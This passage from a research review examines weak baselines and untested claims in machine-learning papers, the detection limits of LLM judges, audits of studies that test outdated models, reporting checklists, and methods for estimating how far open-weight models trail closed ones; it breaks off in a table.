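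The gap between 80% and 8% is partly due to how the groups were selected. Papers had to compare speeds to be in the group of 76, but not to be in the group of 60. Seven of the 60 compared speeds anywhere, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, which is close to the 80% in the other group. The other 53 left out the comparison, which is better evidence of reporting bias, although some of them may not have been aiming for speed.

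### Untested claims about open-weight models

Some papers omit the relevant baseline. If a developer credits a model's performance to a new component, the natural baseline is the same model without it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) checked how often technical reports on open-weight models include this comparison.

Türkoğlu started from 171 language-model designs in a widely used code library and excluded the 80 that had no linked paper, which probably removed the worst-documented models. The rest led to 64 suitable reports, and Türkoğlu drew 40 of them at random, sampling each year in proportion to its number of reports. Two language models read each report and had to support every finding with a quotation, and a third settled disagreements. No person had checked the models' readings. The first two models agreed on the type of test for 78% of the claims that both had listed.

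In 28 of the reports, developers claimed a total of 73 new designs or training methods. They tested 19 of these (26%) by comparing models with and without the change, keeping model size and training data the same. For another 20 (27%), they changed other things at the same time, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the new design or method. The remaining 34 (47%) had no comparison. DeepSeek made three of the 73 claims in its V4 report and tested none of them.

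These figures concern the explanation for a model's performance, so V4 may be as capable as its scores suggest even if nobody knows which component made it so. The untested claims may also be true, but the re-tuning experiments give some reason for doubt, since many plausible changes to the Transformer did not help when other researchers tried them. The shares are also sensitive to single reports. LongCat-Flash accounts for nine of the 73 claims, none with a controlled test.

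### Gains close to the measurement error

Many researchers now use one language model to grade another's answers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the smallest difference such a judge can detect and compared it with the gains that papers claim.

Suppose that *m* judges each score two systems once on the same *n* questions. The smallest difference that stands out from the noise, at the usual 95% level, is about

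1.96 × √(2 × E), where E = Q ÷ n + J ÷ m + R ÷ (n × m).

Q measures how much the systems' relative scores change from question to question, J measures how much they change from judge to judge, and R is the remaining variation. Adding questions reduces the Q and R terms but leaves J ÷ m unchanged. On MT-Bench, a popular set of 80 questions, Anand found that the threshold with one judge was 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80. It would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions, based on Anand's figures.

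Anand searched for the claimed gains with five queries fixed in advance, which returned 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, and drew 320 of them at random. Models could code 312 of these, of which 227 used a judge to compare systems. A human check of 30 papers agreed with the automated coding 88% of the time. Anand could convert 60 of the claimed gains to the 0–5 scale. Their median was 0.28 points, below the thresholds of 0.41 to 1.24 that Anand had measured on four sets of questions.

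Most of those 60 gains came from tests whose thresholds nobody has measured. Anand estimates that 60–73% of them are too small to detect, but regards this as an upper limit. The closest comparison uses the 17 gains on MT-Bench, which had a median of 0.17 and were all below that test's threshold of 0.54.

Even that threshold may be somewhat high. Anand used a general scoring guide instead of MT-Bench's own, and the nine judges included an old model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. A rough calculation from Anand's figures suggests that using only the six current judges would lower the threshold to about 0.4. Some of the 17 gains might then exceed the threshold, but the median gain would still be less than half of it.

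A gain below the threshold may also be real. The threshold allows for disagreement between judges, so one judge might find the gain every time while another would not.

Asking a judge which of two answers is better gave more consistent results, but the published gains were still small. The median rise in win rate across 53 such claims was 7 percentage points, and 37 of the rises were below a threshold of about 10 points. Showing a system's answer first raised its win rate by 8.6 points on average, so a paper that did not vary the order could report a typical gain for a system that was no better.

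### Why weak comparisons persist

Most explanations start with what helps a paper get published. Lin quotes a complaint by Sculley and colleagues about a "research and publication culture that emphasizes wins", where a win is a new method beating old ones. Tuning the baseline carefully can only shrink the win, and Lin suspects that researchers therefore tune it less, without intending to deceive. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, add that the people who invent a method usually also judge whether it is the best available. One of their examples is Anthropic's release of Claude 3, which used GPT-4 as a baseline although the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was available. Türkoğlu conjectures that developers would rather spend computing power on a better model than on a controlled test.

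These researchers counted things that bad incentives would produce, such as one-sided abstracts, but they didn't measure motives. They found some clear cases of selective reporting. In three solver papers, for example, the abstract used a weaker baseline than the results section. Weak baselines can also result from lack of knowledge, which McGreivy and Hakim blame for many breaches of their second rule. They note that even specialists struggle to predict which standard solver will be fastest.

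Poor documentation makes it hard to tell how often baselines are weak. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 78% of articles in that field gave no information about how the researchers tuned their baselines. Some of those researchers may have tuned them well without reporting it.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many papers written by AI agents also compare mainly with older or easier baselines. The claim comes from its discussion of a paper that omitted a very similar earlier method, and that discussion gives no rate. Agents have no careers to advance, so career pressure cannot fully explain the problem, unless they learned the habit from papers written under that pressure.

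Researchers disagree about copying baseline scores from earlier papers. Lin praises language researchers' custom of copying the previous paper's results table because it keeps strong competitors in the comparison. Türkoğlu warns that copied scores may come from different test conditions. Developers copied at least some scores in 22 of the 40 reports and reran all the competing models themselves in only eight.

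Rerunning a baseline brings back the risk of undertuning it. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of papers in its collection gave at least one result significantly below a score already published for the same method. The share of individual results that are too low could be much smaller, because a paper with many results has many chances to include a low one. If one result in ten were too low, a paper with ten independent results would have a 65% chance of containing at least one. The rate was lower for a group of tests with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up the best known score. It therefore seems sensible to rerun the baseline, check it against the best published result, and explain any shortfall.

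### Whether the rates apply elsewhere

None of these surveys covers a randomly chosen field. Yang and colleagues set out to test a complaint Lin had already made, and McGreivy and Hakim chose fluid equations partly because they knew the subject. A rate of 79% in such a field may be weak evidence about machine learning in general.

A later audit, *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), supports this objection. It applied McGreivy and Hakim's two rules to a neighbouring field, in which engineers compute the best layout of material in a structure. Only 8 of 28 speed claims (29%, 95% confidence interval 13–49%) broke either rule. All eight broke the rule on equal accuracy, as did a little over half of the fluid papers. The true rate could be higher, because the papers often gave too little detail to judge whether the standard solver was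 efficient.

The objection applies less to Türkoğlu and Anand, who each selected papers at random from a defined list. But those lists covered only certain open-weight models and papers found by certain searches, and neither study counted weak baselines directly. Ellington and colleagues covered several sciences, but their 36 tasks are too few to represent machine learning as a whole.

None of these surveys estimates a rate for the whole field, and Leech and colleagues state that their catalogue of bad practices does not show how common those practices are. Averaging the published rates would not give a field-wide estimate, because they measure different things. The 33% in search research is the share of papers whose baseline fell below a 2004 median, the 67% in graph learning is the share with at least one low result, and the 79% for fluid equations is the share of claimed wins that used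 an unfair speed comparison. A field-wide estimate would need a random sample of machine-learning papers, as well as reviewers who know the strongest baseline for each one.

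## Published evaluations that test superseded models

Tests of superseded models tend to make current AI look less capable than it is, whereas weak baselines mostly exaggerate the gains from new methods. The tested model may be old or weaker than others its developer offered, or the researchers may have run it with settings that reduced its performance.

### Age, tier and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from the first quarter of 2026. By then OpenAI had been selling the stronger GPT-5 for months.

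Tier matters because developers often sell several versions of a model at different prices. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and the more capable Claude 3 Opus on the same day. Researchers who tested only Sonnet that week were using a new model, but their results could not show what Anthropic's best model could do.

Settings include whether a model may use tools such as web search, and whether it uses a reasoning mode to work through a problem at length before answering. If researchers report that GPT-5.5 Pro failed at a task but don't say whether reasoning mode was on, readers cannot tell whether the model or the setting caused the failure.

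### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor published the first version of their audit in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched OpenAlex, a public research database, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, which left 18,574 papers in which researchers tested a named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and groups all other papers together.

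For each paper they calculated

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model the researchers tested.

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 has 150 points. Each paper is scored by the best model tested, which favors papers that compare several. Even so, the median gap to the best model available was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers with usable scores. In 17% of those papers, the researchers had tested the best model available.

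A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier rose by an average of about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. At the faster rate of 2 points a month that Mozilla's figures imply for 2026, it would equal about five months.

The gap grew by 4.07 points with each year of publication, which means that the models in papers improved about two thirds as fast as the frontier. But the median gap did not rise steadily. It was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. In 2023, 95% of papers had a gap of either zero or 12.63, the distance between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so that year's median mostly reflects which of those two models researchers picked. If the frontier speeds up, the gap in points will grow even for papers that stay ten months behind.

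The gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, the lowest and highest of the fields. It was 12.63 points in journal papers and 2.91 in preprints.

Gringras and Salahshoor checked the extraction themselves by separately coding a sample of 450 papers. They agreed fairly well on most questions, but not on which model was a paper's main one. Agreement on that question was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.80 their own plan required. The plan called for them to stop and revalidate, but they instead switched to taking the highest-scoring tested model, a rule that a program can apply without judgement. The sample also came only from papers that a language model had already accepted, so the check could not measure how many suitable papers the extraction rejected.

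### How firm the 10-point figure is

The calculation depends on the date of each test, but only 877 (18.4%) of the 4,757 papers with readable full text stated one. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

The 180 days approximate the usual wait between submission and publication, and leave no time for analysing the results and writing them up. Many journal studies therefore probably ran their tests earlier than the audit assumes, when the frontier was lower, so their real gap would be smaller. Preprints often appear soon after the work is done, so dating their tests half a year before publication makes them look too close to the frontier. This assumption may explain some of the large difference between journals and preprints.

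The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Papers | Median gap (points) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 12,668 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| Test on the day of publication | 12,671 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| Test a year before publication | 12,649 | 3.83 | 1.83 |
| Only papers that state the test date | 746 | 3.52 | not given |
| Unversioned "ChatGPT" dated by period | 12,685 | 9.01 | 3.42 |
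| Papers with unversioned "ChatGPT" left out | 10,009 | 7.49 | 4.43 |
| Unversioned "ChatGPT" taken as the best model it offered | 12,685 | 2.21 | 3.92 |
| Oldest listed model instead of the best one | 12,669 | 14.01 | 5.09 |

The 746 papers that state their test dates have a median gap of 3.52, about a third of the headline figure. This measurement is more reliable because it doesn't require guessing when the tests were run, but the sample is less representative. Papers with readable full text come more often from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was unusually small in 2024. Researchers who record a test date may also choose their models more carefully.

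Assuming a one-year delay gives almost the same median, 3.83. But for more than 5,000 papers, a delay that long would put the test before the model's release, so the audit has to use the release date instead, which keeps the gap small.

The name "ChatGPT" is as much of a problem as the dates, because OpenAI has changed the model behind it many times and 1,897 of the papers gave nothing more specific. The main analysis treats all of these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. The full text named the actual model in 189 cases, and the assumption made the gap too large in 119 of these and too small in none. Correcting the 189 papers left the overall median at 10.45, but they are only a tenth of the group. The lowest figure in the table, 2.21, understates the gap because it assumes that every researcher used the best model on any ChatGPT subscription.

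Incomplete coverage is less of a concern for the headline result. The search found only about 60% of the relevant papers on two broad topics that Gringras and Salahshoor checked, but a sample of the papers it missed had tested models that were, if anything, slightly older. About a third of the included papers are left out of the main figure, nearly all because no tested model had an ECI score, and their gap is unknown.

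The gap stayed positive under every assumption the audit tried and on two other capability scales, so there is little doubt that most researchers tested models below the frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain. A typical gap of 4 points fits the evidence about as well as one of 10, and changing two assumptions together, which the audit did not do, could lower the estimate further.

### Cheaper siblings and missing settings

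To measure the choice of tier, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for a stronger model from the same family that was available at the time of the test and had been released within 90 days of the tested one. They found one for 4,014 papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points between the two models. Because the group includes only papers for which a stronger model existed, every gap is positive by construction, so the median cannot show that researchers tend to choose weaker tiers.

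The size of the tier gap also depends on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 and GPT-4 of March 2023, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4's release one day earlier, which would put the pair outside the 90-day window. Correcting that date lowers the median tier gap to 8.54. On another scale, the Artificial Analysis index, the median tier gap is zero.

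It is easier to establish that papers omit model settings. Among 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% stated whether it was on. Abstracts have little room for such details, but only 21.2% of full texts stated it. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every applicable setting, and none of 705 education papers did.

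A reader could still avoid being misled if the abstract named the model in its conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, with a 95% confidence interval of 47.3% to 57.9%. This is a corrected figure. The extraction model flagged about 42% of abstracts, but a comparison with human labels showed that it caught only about 75% of the general claims and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. A rough version of the correction is

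true share ≈ (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.42 − 0.05) ÷ (0.75 − 0.05) ≈ 53%.

The two human coders used different thresholds, so the share is 50.2% with one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's. The odds of a general claim rose about 23% with each year of publication.

Some of these general claims are justified. Testing eight current models supports a statement about "language models" better than testing one old model does, but the audit counts both alike.

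The audit also counts papers that meet four criteria: they trail the frontier by at least 12 points, have at least one problem with their settings, make a general claim and lack a human comparison. In the four fields where a human comparison would be expected, 790 of 8,921 papers (8.9%) met all four. This rate mostly reflects the definition. It rises to 36.8% if either a general claim or a missing human comparison is enough, while only one paper in 9,434 qualifies if all three of the audit's settings problems are required.

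Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortfalls might multiply. If nine steps each kept 90% of a model's performance, 39% would remain. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades to reach 9.9%, about 12% of the original score.

That 12% does not estimate how much missing settings lower scores in real papers. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on the test, and each of those also swaps in an older model. The step labelled as a change of scaffold, for example, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other six are inferred from the nearest public comparisons. Multiplying the steps assumes they act independently, but a strength in one setting can make up for a weakness in another.

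### Medical research

Medicine has the most evidence of this kind, some of it measured in time instead of capability. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for January 2023 to June 2026. In 5,775 of them, the title or abstract named a model whose release they could date. The average time from the newest named model's release to the paper's publication rose from 1.33 quarters to 6.08 (about four months to eighteen).

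Part of that rise was unavoidable, because a model that its developer has stopped updating gets three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that the average would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Researchers offset 56% of the drift by moving to newer models.

On this measure, the lag grew by about four months a year. The Frontier Lag audit found that the lag grew by 4.07 points a year, which also equals about four months of frontier progress at the average pace. The match may be partly coincidence, since one study measures the lag up to publication and the other up to the test. But it makes it less likely that the lag in the audit grew only because frontier progress sped up.

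Both studies are weakened by putting "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, 2,070 records fall into that family, with a median age of eight quarters. The full-text check in the audit suggests that many of those studies used a newer model.

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use an AI system or not, provide the strongest evidence about clinical use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial appeared 21 months after the release of its model, compared with three months for preprints. They attribute this lag to the choice of model rather than the slow pace of trials. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 36 named a discontinued family. The other 22, which named families still under development, were no further behind than other kinds of study.

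The paper's method of dating models weakens this argument. It assigns each study the latest release in the model's family before publication. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 would get the date of a later GPT-4 release that its researchers never used, which would hide the delay. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current, then took two years, would be counted as if its researchers had chosen a discontinued model. Slow research may therefore explain much of the pattern, and the paper acknowledges that 22 trials are too few to rule this out.

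Few trials exist, so the choice of model in each one matters. Bin Tareaf and colleagues counted 84 randomised trials, 0.7% of their records. Gringras and Salahshoor describe another review, by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), which found 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to September 2025. OpenAI made 65.7% of the models tested across that review, which means that much of the medical evidence about "AI" concerns one company's products.

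Reporting is better in leading journals, though still incomplete. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) checked 159 papers from the top tenth of medical journals. According to Gringras and Salahshoor's summary, 96.9% of these papers gave the model version, 50.9% the date of the queries, and 49.1% the exact prompt, while 6.3% stated whether the model had web access. In the broader audit, 28% of medical papers gave a test date.

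Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only the titles and abstracts of trials, and found a version or similar detail for only half of those that named a model. They concluded that nobody can tell which version the rest tested. The high rate of version reporting casts doubt on that conclusion, since the missing details may well be in the methods sections.

### When an old model is still informative

An old model's successes should hold for newer models more often than its failures. If GPT-4o can summarise a patient's record, its successors very likely can too, and they might be able to even if GPT-4o cannot. For example, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation, describes models that produced inconsistent summaries two years earlier and whose successors now match human experts on some tasks.

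Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference in gap between papers with negative conclusions and papers with positive ones. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. Negative papers had a gap 0.90 points larger in journals but 1.72 points smaller in preprints. If weak models were behind many of the discouraging results, negative papers should have larger gaps, so there is no good evidence that old models have tilted the literature as a whole towards pessimism. Individual conclusions may still be out of date, but the audit did not rerun the tests on current models, which would be necessary to find out which ones are.

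Many people also use the cheaper models. A hospital that plans to buy a low-cost system needs evidence about that system, not just the most expensive one. This is a good reason to test GPT-4o mini, but it does not justify a conclusion about "AI" that omits the model's name. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with only affordable models, defined as those costing at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic one, but they lacked past prices and never ran it. Their audit therefore does not measure how far the models tested in papers trail those that most people could afford.

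Another reply is that careful research takes time. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the law professor Julia Powles argues that without peer-reviewed studies the only checks on AI systems are internal to the companies that build them. By contrast, researchers writing in Times Higher Education consider data on students' use of generative AI obsolete for teaching and policy if publication takes two years. They suggest that journals fast-track such work or that researchers post preprints.

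Slow review widens the gap by the time anyone reads the paper, but it cannot explain a gap that already existed on the day of the test. Subtracting one row of the audit's table from another would not isolate the effect of review, because the rows use different assumed dates and partly different papers. Cost and limited access probably also push researchers towards older models, but neither the audit nor the medical study measured how much.

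### Reporting checklists

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model and test dates, the model's tier, any comparison with humans or anything else, settings such as reasoning and tools, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items: the exact model identifier, a claim that suits the model's tier, and the reasoning mode, if there is one. Researchers who tested gpt-5.4-mini could make claims about systems in everyday use, but not about the frontier. Reporting the three items would take about two sentences.

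The proposal is unfinished because VERSIO-AI's separate specification has a different rule for rejection, based on the model version and the test date, and its creators have not yet reconciled the two. The specification's rule would help readers more in measuring lag. The audit had to guess the test date for about 94% of the papers behind its main figure, and a date would take only a few words to add.

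Other checklists overlap with this one. CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials, TRIPOD-LLM covers prediction studies in medicine, and Ko and colleagues used a third, MI-CLEAR-LLM. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, notes that older AI guidelines do not suit models that can give different answers to the same question.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) presents eight guidelines for such research. It cites an attempt to reproduce 18 papers that had used OpenAI's models and shared their materials. Only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results. The paper recommends including an open model as a baseline so that others can repeat that part of the study even if the closed model has changed or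 disappeared. Since open-weight models usually trail the frontier, such a baseline works best alongside a current closed model.

A checklist lets readers see how old a model is, but it does not give researchers access to current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for that access. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials either name the newest model at registration and adapt as others appear, or treat the model as a replaceable part. If the model is replaced midway, fewer patients use each version, so researchers can learn less about any one of them.

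## How a gap between open and closed models is turned into months

Researchers usually measure the lag between open and closed models by comparing the dates on which each reached the same score. That score is either a result on a single benchmark or an estimate of the model's ability that combines many benchmarks.

### Recording when models cross a score

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from spring 2026, measures the gap on 17 benchmarks, most of which it divides into thresholds 5 percentage points apart. The gap at each threshold is the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model first doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those gaps was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

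The calculation assumes that somebody tested every important model. If nobody tested the first open model able to reach 60%, the lag is measured to a later open model and comes out too long. Missing the first closed model has the opposite effect, because the lag is then measured from a later starting date. Claude Opus 4.7 judged, threshold by threshold, whether the recorded models were plausibly the first to cross. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to accept a data point it had rejected. The remaining data set was small, with about 110 points, and involved a fair amount of judgement.

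An open model can also pass several score thresholds at once. Suppose the best open model scores 20% and a new one scores 40%. Closed models reached 25% ten months ago and 40% five months ago. The new model is five months behind judged by its own score, but it also passes lower thresholds that closed models reached up to ten months ago. The analysis records all of these gaps, counting each pair of models only once per benchmark. For this reason, one of its data points links Kimi K2.5 to a gap of about ten months, although the model itself was less far behind. Recording every threshold therefore tends to give a longer lag than using only each new model's own score.

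### One scale for models that took different tests

Few benchmarks are useful for long. A test that separates today's models would have given every model from 2023 a score near zero, and today's models would all score near 100% on the tests of 2023. To compare models across several years, researchers borrow item response theory from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. In its simplest form,

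P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should get half the answers right. It should get 73% right if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

Suppose model A scores 73% on test X and 27% on test Y. Its ability is one unit above the difficulty of X and one unit below that of Y, so Y is two units harder than X. Model B has taken only Y and scored 50%, which puts it one unit above A. We can predict that B would score about 88% on X. Without A's results on both tests, we couldn't compare a score on X with a score on Y.

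Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They also gave each benchmark a slope:

expected score = sigmoid(slope × (ability − difficulty)).

In the ECI's formula, a small difference in ability changes the score a lot on a benchmark with a steep slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. By the formula, a model 8 points above that difficulty would score about 84% on ARC-AGI and 65% on WeirdML, so the same capability gap can look large on one test and modest on another.

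A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the observed scores. The data alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. If that still held, a gap of 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

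Because the program estimates all the scores together, new results can change an old model's score. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the score of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version rose from 139.6 to 142.2, and that of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144.2 to 147.3. The gap between them grew much less, from 4.5 to 5.1 points. Epoch also switched from one score per setting to one per model, which may explain some of the change. Comparing two models within one edition of the index is safer than comparing scores from different editions.

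The assumption that one number can describe a model is false, as Ho and colleagues admit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. This specialisation distorts the estimate most when a model has few results. If three of its four scores come from coding tests and it is unusually good at coding, its estimated ability will be too high.

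### Lag at release and lag today

Raschka took scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 days on 3 December. Neither that model nor Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached the same level first, changed between those dates. The lag grew because 29 days passed without a better open model.

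The two figures answer slightly different questions:

lag at release = date of the open weights − date a closed model first reached that score

lag today = today's date − date a closed model first reached that score

The current lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. An estimate made at release therefore measures the lag at a low point. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, which it had planned to do on 27 July. If Moonshot kept to that date and no other open model beat K3 before K3.1 Pro arrived 100 days later, the lag grew to 195 days and then fell to 64. It would have averaged 145 days over those 100 days, about 50% longer than at release.

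Both of Raschka's figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking lag measures how long open models will take to match the current best closed model, which on 3 December was Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody can observe that lag until an open model matches that model.

The two can differ by more than a year. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Raschka puts it 71 days behind at release. Counting back 71 days gives 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Yet TIME reported Epoch's finding that the same model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The tests were different, but both figures could be right, because one release can surpass a closed model from 2023 and also match one from two months earlier.

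The backward-looking lag depends on how fast closed models have been improving, and the forward-looking one on how fast open models will improve:

forward-looking lag ≈ gap ÷ future rate of improvement of open models.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a 12-point gap meant a six-month lag. If open models gained 1.5 points a month, they would need eight months to reach today's frontier.

Progress comes in steps, so a new model usually falls between two earlier ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That put it between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3's launch. Comparing smooth trend lines for Chinese and American models gave a gap of 6.1 months. (Comparing countries is not quite the same as comparing open and closed models, since Alibaba has kept some of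 its strongest models closed.) In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi relied more on judgement than measurement and placed the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to a restricted group on 7 April 2026. The trend for all Chinese models reached Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 11 months after that release, and the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reached it after 8.6 and 8.8 months. More than three of those months had already passed when K3 appeared, so only the rest of each lag was a forecast.

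### Unfinished gaps and lucky records

Open models have not yet matched some of the scores that closed models have reached, and leaving those scores out makes the average lag look too short. Suppose closed models reached four scores six months ago. Open models have since matched two of them, after two and four months, so the average lag for those two is three months. The other two lags are already six months and still growing, so the average for all four must be at least 4.5 months.

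The problem is worst for recent closed models. A threshold that a closed model first crossed three months ago can only contribute a finished gap of three months or less, so a chart that dates each gap by the closed model will appear to show open models catching up. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this by dating each gap by the open model that ended it. Every gap is therefore finished by the month it is assigned to, which makes January 2025 and April 2026 comparable. However, the analysis cannot measure how long unfinished gaps will last. If open models stopped improving, it would gain no new data points, so its estimate would stay the same while the current lag grew.

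Luck mostly has the opposite effect, making the lag look longer. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true level, and the side with more models tested has more chances of a lucky score. Suppose chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten equally good closed models should score about 4.6 points above their true level, and the best of two equally good open models about 1.7 points above theirs. If closed models improve by 3 points a month on that test, the 2.9-point difference adds about a month to the measured lag. Combining many benchmarks reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the frontier on any index still consists of whichever models scored highest.

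### Epoch's estimates since 2024

In late 2024 Epoch put the best open models about one year behind the best closed ones, according to TIME. That estimate came before the ECI, so it is not directly comparable with later estimates.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of about three months on the ECI since January 2023. The calculated value was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), and the average capability gap was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). Epoch drew one line for the best open score over time and another for the best score overall, then averaged the horizontal distance between them at the scores both lines covered. This average left out levels that no open model had reached, and excluding these unfinished gaps can make the lag look shorter. However, newer open models such as gpt-oss-120b had too few results for an ECI score, so Epoch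 thought the gap at that moment probably looked larger than it was.

In May 2026 Epoch AI changed the calculation. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11 points. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different calculations, and four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval.

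Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when the closed model is "not significantly better". To test this, it refits the index many times on resampled scores and checks whether the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

Under the 5% rule, poorer data about a model can shorten its measured lag. Suppose an open model scores 4 points below a closed one. If the standard error of the difference is 2 points, the open model comes out ahead in about 2% of refits, so it does not count as caught up. With fewer test results, the standard error might be 3 points. The open model would then come out ahead in about 9% of refits and count as caught up.

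The rate of 2 points a month implied by these averages is too fast. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. Scores for individual models in 2026 fit that slower rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 154.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released a little over four months later, scored 159.4. At 1.2 points a month, an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months. Six months is therefore a better estimate than four, which relies on counting near misses as ties.

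Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to 29 October 2026, contains no newer estimate of the general lag. Barry's October estimate covers only cybersecurity. The latest gap in points comes from Mozilla, which showed the best closed model 5 ECI points ahead of the best open one on 1 September. At 1.2 points a month, that gap is a little over four months. But this figure is for a single day soon after the release of Kimi K3, so it doesn't prove that the average gap has narrowed since May.

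### Which date counts as a model's arrival

Raschka and Epoch both count from public release, but a developer may have a model for months before that. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) state in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

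The choice of starting date can change the lag by several months. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so at least one open model had passed Fable 5's level by 4 November 2026. The table counts the days to 4 November from four possible starting dates.

| Starting point | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
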